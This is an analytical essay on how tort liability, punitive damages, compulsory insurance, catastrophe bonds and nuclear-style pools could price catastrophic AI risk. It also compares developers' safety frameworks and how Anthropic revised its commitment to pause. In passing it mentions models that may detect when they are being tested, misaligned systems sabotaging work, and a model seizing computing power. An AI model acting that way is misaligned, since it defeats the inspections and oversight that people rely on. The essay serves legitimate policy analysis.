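Weil defines *N* by what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. A developer's stated probability is evidence of that estimate but doesn't determine it. Weil told AXRP that the jury would be asking about the risk from the system that failed, not how likely AI in general is to cause human extinction.

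The table shows how much depends on the answer. Each row assumes a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of a compensable accident.

| Invented source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Award per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expert witness | 0.0001% | $1 billion |
| Developer's internal risk report | 0.01% | $100 billion |
| Plaintiff's expert witness | 0.1% | $1 trillion |
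| Amodei's 25 percent, wrongly applied to one model | 25% | $250 trillion |

An internal estimate for the model in question would be the most useful evidence a plaintiff could find. The developer would call it a rough guess, and a sceptic such as LeCun would presumably testify that the risk was close to zero. The developer might also argue for a lower *N* on the grounds that it displaces more dangerous rivals. Weil's definition covers harm arising from the defendant's conduct and leaves open whether to allow such a credit. Courts probably shouldn't allow it, because a developer could then avoid punitive damages by making a claim about its rivals that nobody can check.

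Weil accepts that these estimates would be difficult, but he points out that regulators also have to judge how large the risk is, and before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. He thinks rough awards would be good enough as long as juries didn't consistently err in one direction. Viscusi's mock jurors tended to punish companies more for having analysed a risk, which is a reason to think real juries might.

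The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule, under which damages would rise with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. This rule would limit juries' discretion, but Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that courts could answer every item with a yes or no.

### Constitutional limits on the award

State law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless, or not at fault, wouldn't owe them. Weil wants to remove that requirement. Economists have long argued that punitive damages should make up for harm that escapes ordinary lawsuits, whatever the defendant's state of mind. Courts haven't adopted this view, and Weil doesn't expect them to, partly because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval. State legislatures could change the rule.

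The federal Constitution would still limit these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the patients' losses, and the $100 billion award would be 10,000 times the $10 million of damage.

The Supreme Court has sometimes counted harm that never happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), a dispute over oil and gas rights, it upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't in the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in earlier cases had been harm to the plaintiff. That limit would exclude harm to nearly everyone who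 would die in an AI catastrophe, because they would not be parties to the lawsuit.

Weil replies that a statute would give developers fair warning, which is one of the Court's main concerns. But a statute wouldn't overcome the objection in *Williams*. A legislature would have a better chance if it charged developers for the risk through a separate penalty paid to the state, instead of giving one patient damages for the deaths of millions who are still alive.

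### The model bill of July 2026

The most detailed proposal for strict liability is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so a court wouldn't have to weigh the Restatement's factors or anyone's p(doom). It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. A developer's public warnings could help prove that its model has that capability.

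The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can recover the whole loss from any of them, and that developer can then seek contributions from the others.

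Under the bill, a company that publishes its model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any version of the model causes within five years. The bill exempts ordinary users, universities, and independent businesses that build on the model, though other laws still apply to them. It also cancels contracts that would make anyone other than a frontier developer cover a developer's liability.

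The bill contains no version of Weil's punitive damages. The drug trial in his example wouldn't qualify, because it injured only 100 people. An accident that killed 99 people and came close to killing a million would also fall below the threshold for deaths. The bill would therefore compensate victims of large disasters but wouldn't charge developers for near misses.

The Future of Life Institute's summary published with the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that "we can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care". That is a reason to enforce negligence law. The summary's better argument for strict liability is that the risk stays high even with safeguards in place.

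None of the enacted laws that Ramakrishnan lists makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes. California law matches one part of the model bill by barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Other proposals use product liability, which usually requires a defect. They include the federal AI LEAD Act and a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would classify frontier models as products.

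According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability for disasters if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Its thresholds include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, much like those in the model bill. A developer's stated probability of catastrophe would matter more under the Illinois rule, because a plaintiff could use it to help prove recklessness.

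### Lost benefits and criminal users

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause even though they collect only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse too often, and patients with ordinary questions will lose useful advice.

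Weil and Shavell would rather subsidise the benefits than exempt developers from liability for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about whether to answer a particular question, because each risky answer would still expose it to a lawsuit. He is right about everyday advice. A high threshold for harm avoids much of this problem, but the model bill partly reintroduces it by counting total deaths over a year. A medical chatbot with millions of users might contribute to 100 deaths in a year while preventing thousands, and its developer would still be strictly liable for the 100.

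Misuse raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would hold the developer liable merely because its model taught him. Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, but the boundaries are unclear. A model that finds flaws in complex software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could draw the line only by asking how dangerous the capability was and whether the developer had a good reason to release it, which courts already ask in negligence cases.

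### Which rule makes developers more careful

Strict liability can also weaken a developer's incentives when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster bankrupts it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, the safer release might persuade a jury that the company was careful and so save it from bankruptcy, which gives it a reason to accept the lower profit. Adding strict liability to negligence, as the model bill does, would remove that reason, because the company would go bankrupt even if it had been careful.

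Weil's best reply is that negligence law requires only established precautions, while a developer that has to pay for every accident gains from inventing better ones. That matters a great deal if nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. But the incentive depends on the developer expecting to pay. It therefore works for accidents the company could survive but fails for the disasters in Ramakrishnan's example, unless something like Weil's punitive damages restores it.

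Weil concedes that those damages could lead a developer to eliminate the small accidents that trigger lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay nothing, and everyone else would lose the warnings those accidents provide. In an economic model by Chen, charging AI companies more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can leave society better off, which supports part of Weil's proposal. But in the same model, liability can't produce the right amount of research aimed specifically at extreme risks, and regulation can do better.

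## Insurance and proof that a developer could pay

If a court orders a developer to pay a trillion dollars, victims can still collect only what the developer has. A company that can't pay the damages it might owe is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell described how such a company spends too little on safety and does too much of whatever is dangerous, because other people bear any loss beyond its assets. It also buys too little insurance, because much of the premium would cover damages it couldn't have paid anyway.

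Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that couldn't pay for a catastrophe and could expect to save $140 million by being negligent. Anthropic is far richer but still couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion in cash when it filed for its share sale, enough to pay victims about 13 cents on the dollar. Victims would also have to compete for that money with suppliers. Rijo reports that by November the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. If suppliers could claim that whole sum in a bankruptcy, everyone would get about 7 cents on the dollar. Suppliers would probably claim much less, though, because they could rent the capacity to somebody else. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, which gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful than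 its cash alone suggests. But much of that value would be lost in the disaster and couldn't be used to compensate victims.

### What a stated probability would cost

A law could make developers insure against the damage they might cause, or prove that they could pay for it themselves. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory cover for some uses of AI, on the model of car insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has to put a price on its probability. If *p* is the chance of the disaster in a given year and *L* is the loss, then

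premium = *p* × *L* × (1 + *k*),

where *k* is the loading, the extra that pays for the insurer's expenses, its profit and the money it must hold in reserve.

Insurance against a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss would cost $10 billion a year before the insurer's markup. One percent a year is roughly Hubinger's 10 percent spread over a decade, although this example applies the rate to a much smaller disaster caused by one company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so the premium would take about 15 percent of it. Anthropic could afford this, but paying $2.5 billion a quarter would have turned its second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of about $1.5 billion.

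The loading, or the markup over expected loss, could matter more than the probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that investors would want 10 to 14 percent a year to cover an AI risk with an expected loss of 2 percent, five to seven times the expected loss. At those rates, insuring the 1 percent risk would cost about as much as Anthropic's revenue.

| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Premium before loading | Premium at five to seven times the expected loss | Share of Anthropic's revenue, with loading |
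|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $50–70 billion | 74–103% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $5–7 billion | 7–10% |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $500–700 million | About 1% |

An insurer would use its own estimate of *p* rather than the chief executive's public figure, but the developer would still have to disclose what it believed. English law requires a business buying insurance to make a "fair presentation of the risk", which includes material facts that its senior managers know and anything a reasonable search would reveal. In most American states, an insurer can cancel a policy if the buyer misrepresented something important on the application. A developer that said 25 percent in public and wrote "remote" on the form would risk having no cover when it made a claim. Buying insurance gives a developer a reason to state the same probability to everyone. A sceptical company would have to persuade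 an underwriter with money at stake that the danger was imaginary.

Insurers can also inspect what they insure, as American boiler insurers have done since the 1860s. An AI insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that tested its models properly. Shavell argued in a 2005 paper that compulsory insurance works when insurers can see how careful a company is, because they can then charge careful companies less. If they can't see this, a fully insured company has even less reason to be careful than a judgment-proof one, because it no longer stands to lose its own assets. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually do much to make their customers safer. AI is also harder to inspect than a boiler, particularly if a model can tell when someone is testing it.

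An insurer whose policy limit is $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. If the law required only low limits, the insurer would be as indifferent to the largest disasters as the developer was.

### Too large for the insurers

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it might not be able to buy enough insurance for a catastrophic AI-related incident. It said its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" against the "scale of harm" from such an incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Anthropic added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).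 A cyber insurance executive at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, 2026).

The warning about capacity is realistic, because a $1 trillion AI disaster would exceed the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. The broker Aon put that capital at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, and reinsurers also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

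Expertise is also scarce. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and AI Frontiers points out that no stable record exists for a technology that changes this fast. Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, but those companies may then ask developers to bear the risk. Sellers notes that Anthropic has already promised unlimited reimbursement to some of its partners or customers.

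Insurers now cover some AI risks, though not catastrophes. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla sells cover for chatbot errors, with backing from insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03 percent of $1 trillion.

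Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the American government to help the AI insurance market grow, partly by having its standards agency keep a database of AI incidents. A database would help insurers price chatbot errors and data leaks, which happen often, but it would help much less with a disaster that has never happened. Allen also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Developers who expect superintelligence within a few years can't sensibly wait that long for AI insurance.

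### Whether an uninsurable company should proceed

Insurers refuse to cover an activity for different reasons, so their refusal doesn't by itself show that nobody should do it. If they lack the capital, a government or a pool of companies could supply it, and the refusal isn't evidence about whether the activity is worthwhile. If they can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the developer should find out more before it increases the risk. The refusal counts most strongly against the developer when insurers can estimate the probability and the premium would be more than the business can earn.

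A developer could still argue, as Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability implies, that a company collects only part of the benefit it creates, so AI could be worth its risks to society without earning enough to pay for them. That is an argument for a subsidy, and legislators should treat it as one. If a government agreed to cover all losses above $500 million, and the developer ran a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, the public would be giving the company a subsidy worth almost $10 billion a year. A developer that asks for this while publicly predicting great profits ought at least to show why taxpayers should pay.

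A developer that says the danger is substantial weakens its own case for free public cover. If its chief executive has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, it can't say that the guarantee would cost the government very little unless it explains why so little of the danger comes from its own models.

### The bargain that nuclear operators got

Congress faced the same choice over nuclear power in the 1950s. Manufacturers and utilities wouldn't build reactors while an accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per plant. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study estimating that a severe accident could cause as many as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The experts who estimated the chance of such an accident gave it figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each reactor. Congress passed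 the Price-Anderson Act that September. The government promised $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the act capped everyone's liability at the total of $560 million, 8 percent of the worst property loss in the study.

The highest of those probabilities was 0.001 percent a year, a thousandth of the 1 percent in the premium example. Congress was willing to legislate even though the estimates varied about as widely as estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe do.

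The present scheme relies much less on the government. The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance, the most available. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5 percent surcharge if claims and legal costs require it. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions come to about $16 billion. Operators pay their contributions in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all of the money. Nobody is liable beyond the insurance and contributions, though Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up several legal defences, so victims needn't prove that anyone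 was careless.

Each operator may have to pay for any other's accident, so operators have a reason to watch one another. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the utilities set up a joint institute that sends experts to inspect members' plants. The threat of tighter regulation was a major reason for this, so the pool is only part of the explanation.

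Critics object most to the cap. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, which is about 12 times what the American scheme could pay. The cap also gives operators a hidden subsidy, and economists have never agreed on its size. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at nearly $22 million a year for each reactor, a later correction reduced that to $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000 in 2008. Congress meant the act to last ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065.

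In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors argued that the cap on liability for nuclear accidents encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because operators still had to satisfy the licensing authorities and would suffer enormous losses of their own in an accident. An AI developer would also suffer such losses, but American law doesn't require a comparable licence to train a frontier model. Capping AI developers' liability without requiring a licence would therefore omit one of the safeguards the Court relied on.

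### Pools and compulsory cover for AI

A pool like the nuclear one would give Anthropic a financial interest in whether xAI tests its models, and would give developers more reason to share safety techniques. It would also pay victims who could show that an AI system had harmed them but not which company had made it. But about 95 reactors share the cost of the nuclear pool, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five companies could match the nuclear fund by promising $3.2 billion each, which Anthropic could pay out of its cash, but to cover $1 trillion they would have to promise $200 billion each.

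Solvency is a bigger worry for AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. People went on buying electricity after Three Mile Island, but an AI catastrophe could ruin every developer's business in the same week, just when their payments to the pool came due. Developers should therefore pay a large part of their contributions in advance. A fund of $100 billion, at $20 billion a company, would be a heavy but realistic expense for firms that commit hundreds of billions to computing.

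The pool would work best alongside a compulsory minimum of cover for each developer. A $1 trillion minimum would amount to a ban, since nobody could buy that much cover. A $1 billion minimum would hardly affect Anthropic, which could pay that much itself, but it might stop a poorly funded company from releasing a model whose damage it couldn't pay for. Weil and colleagues add that the people who misuse models are often judgment-proof themselves. A terrorist group, for example, won't buy insurance and couldn't pay its victims. This is a reason to make developers carry cover for misuse, at least where the law holds them liable for it.

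They also propose punitive damages for near misses, which would give insurers a reason to price catastrophes too large for them to cover. But some states, including California, forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so legislators there would also have to change that rule.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes raising the money from investors instead of insurers. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds against hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high return. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to cover the losses and the investors lose it. AI developers could issue similar bonds and pay a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of their safety practices.

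The bond's terms have to define what counts as a disaster. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, the money goes to the right people but may take years to arrive. A bond that pays after a measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power, would release the money sooner, but the event might not hurt anyone. A bond that pays when AI losses across the industry pass a set total avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but weakens each company's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests a sensible compromise, in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court then decides who gets it.

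The problem is that the amounts are small. AI Frontiers assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Anthropic took in $10 million roughly every 80 minutes in the third quarter, so a surcharge on a $10 million payment would hardly change how it trains a model. The cover would be less than half a percent of the cash Anthropic already had. AI Frontiers calls its estimate a floor and projects that the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, but even that is small compared with what a developer could set aside on its own.

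Investors may also be wary because a disaster that triggered an AI bond would probably hit AI shares too, whereas hurricanes don't usually bring down the stock market. AI Frontiers replies that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest the risk is higher than developers think. It might, but investors could also stay away because they couldn't estimate the risk or already owned too much AI stock. A bond price would still be useful because, unlike a p(doom) survey, it would provide a public estimate from people who lose money if they are too optimistic.

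### Public reinsurance, and disasters nobody has seen

Governments have backed insurers before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed in 2002 to pay most of the insurers' losses above a deductible, without charging them in advance. Britain set up Pool Re with insurers in 1993, after IRA bombings in the City of London. Insurers pay for the cover, their payments build up a fund, and the Treasury lends money only if the fund runs out. A public scheme for AI should follow the British example, because a free guarantee would remove the price that makes insurance useful.

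To set a price, the scheme would need estimates for disasters that have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. They took the idea from an exercise in which the US government asks terrorism insurers to work out their losses from an imaginary attack. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and the scenario specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

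The earlier premium formula can cover several disasters by adding their expected losses. Suppose underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion, and that an engineered pathogen has a 0.1 percent chance and would cost $5 trillion. The expected annual losses are $1 billion and $5 billion, so the premium would be $6 billion a year before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. A developer that proved its safeguards halved the pathogen risk would save $2.5 billion a year, so it would know how much those safeguards were worth in premiums.

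These numbers are invented, and the real ones would also be guesses. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what a given bomb would cost them, not how likely it is, so it is a precedent only for estimating losses, the easier half of the job. Psychologists have also found that people tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories because they show how a disaster would unfold and what might stop it, and they argue that working through the details can also reduce exaggerated fears. Keeping the people who write the stories separate from the underwriters should help, but premiums still won't account for disasters that nobody has imagined.

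### What no policy can pay for

Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that insurance would pay nobody after human extinction, because there would be no survivors to pay. An insurer therefore has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, and premiums in a competitive market would leave it out.

A government could still charge developers for catastrophic risk in advance. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme in which developers pay fees according to their estimated risk, including the risk of extinction. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers' own staff, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. The fees would fund safety research. The probabilities that staff gave would affect what their company owed, which would test how firmly they believed those numbers. Staff would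 also be tempted to give lower numbers, so the survey's rewards would have to be large enough to outweigh that temptation.

No developer could pay a fee based on the full expected loss from human extinction. American regulators value preventing one death at $13 million, so the loss of eight billion lives comes to about $104 quadrillion. For a yearly chance of one in ten million, the fee would be $10.4 billion, slightly more than the premium for a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion. For a yearly chance of 1 percent, it would be about nine times the world's annual economic output.

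A developer responsible for even a tiny part of such a risk couldn't afford to pay for it in full. Any fee it could afford would only reward it for reducing the danger, without giving it permission to impose the rest. The government would still have to inspect the models beforehand and be able to refuse cover, and a developer refused cover would have to be barred from going ahead.

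## What developers' own safety frameworks already commit them to

No American regulator can refuse a developer permission to train a frontier model, but developers have written their own rules about when to hold one back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies spell out what such promises mean in their frontier safety frameworks.

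### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A developer's framework starts with something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Staff test each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company protects the model's weights against theft and adds safeguards, such as software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Somebody then decides whether those safeguards are good enough for the company to release the model or continue training.

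Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers misaligned systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry differ most from its plans for itself on automated research. It recommends that a developer whose models reach the automated-research threshold make a strong argument that no insider, including its chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends protecting the models' weights at roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop most routine operations by the best state hackers. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations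 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

If Anthropic's safeguards fall short of its recommendations, it has to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In any other case, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

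Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's November filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Amodei therefore has the main say, and he doesn't have to mention his 25 percent estimate when he decides.

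### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model High if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and must then have adequate safeguards before release. It rates a model Critical if the model could open up new routes to severe harm. For Critical models, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, and says it will halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

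One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace. Anthropic would therefore reach its threshold much earlier, but OpenAI has committed to do more when it reaches its own.

OpenAI's chief executive makes the decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Because the rival must already have acted, OpenAI can't justify the change by predicting that somebody else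 would build the technology anyway.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires Google's internal governance bodies to approve a written argument that a model is safe enough before its general release if the model has reached a "critical capability level". The September 2025 version extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

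Meta's February 2025 framework has one of the plainest stopping rules. Meta will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe by cyberattack or by chemical or biological weapon, if the company can't reduce the danger. Because of the word "uniquely", the rule wouldn't cover a model that only matches what a terrorist could already get elsewhere, such as from a competitor.

xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits on Grok's behaviour. Before release, Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easy to check but lenient. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

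### How Anthropic reworded its promise to stop

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, included a general commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes this commitment.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What rivals' conduct could change |
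|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models | It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| October 2024 | Not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | To publish safety goals and Risk Reports | Its promises to delay apply only in stated competitive situations |
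| April 2026 | The same, noting that it remains free to pause | The same |

Anthropic also made a smaller revision on 14 May 2025, narrowing the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with unguarded access, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it should expect people to doubt its reasons.

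The main change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic's announcement (2026) emphasised new transparency and accountability measures. The current text is more explicit that the company gave up its earlier promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

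This turns the argument that rivals would build it anyway into company policy. Yet Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It could have kept its original promise and added an exception for that situation, under conditions like OpenAI's, but it made delay the exception instead.

After readers found the February text unclear, Anthropic added a note that it remains free to pause. It says on its policy page that it had always been free to do so. Any company is free to stop making its own product, so the note creates no duty.

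### What a 25 percent estimate sets off

The thresholds in these frameworks depend on what a model can do, how it behaves in tests, how much people rely on it, or how quickly AI is improving. None of them would change if Amodei raised his estimate of catastrophe from 25 percent to 50. A developer can therefore believe that AI will probably end in disaster and still comply with its framework, as long as its models stay below the thresholds or have the required safeguards.

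Anthropic's policy contains a partial exception. If the company determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must also publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

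Amodei's defence of Anthropic depends on that comparison. But his 25 percent estimate doesn't by itself trigger the extra requirements, because it is a remark about the future rather than a company finding about present systems. Even if Anthropic found the industry's risk high, it could avoid the requirements by saying that the benefits alone justified going ahead. It then wouldn't be relying on the comparison, and the chief executive and scaling officer could approve the report without the board.

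Anthropic's ratings in its August 2026 report were far below "high". According to a blogger's summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and kept automated research at "low", though with less confidence. Anthropic had announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the main claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, so they can't compare it with Hubinger's 10 percent for the next decade.

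The public still learned far more from the 186-page report than it has from any p(doom). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report revealed a lot of new, sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. One example in the blogger's summary is an eleven-month gap, which the company hadn't noticed earlier, in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse.

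### Limits on the risk itself

Some researchers want developers to say how much risk they will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define such a limit as a probability of a given amount of harm, for example one chance in 10,000 a year of a disaster that kills a million people. They advise companies to use the limit to set their capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on those thresholds, because risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough. They think regulators should ultimately set the limits, as regulators already do for other dangerous industries.

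Suppose, using invented numbers, that five groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, one in 50 gets past the safeguards, and one in 100 of those kills a million people. The expected number of disasters is 5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or a risk of about one in 1,000. To meet a limit of one in 10,000, the developer would have to improve its safeguards until only one group in 500 got through, which gives engineers a target that a requirement for "adequate safeguards" doesn't.

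Showing that the safeguards meet the target is harder. If testers make *n* realistic attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident that the safeguards' true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 500, they would need about 1,500 attempts without a success. If 50 groups a year were trying instead of five, the developer would need a failure rate of one in 5,000, and testers would need about 15,000 attempts to show it. Nobody knows how many groups will try, and testers may not attack as cleverly as a real terrorist would.

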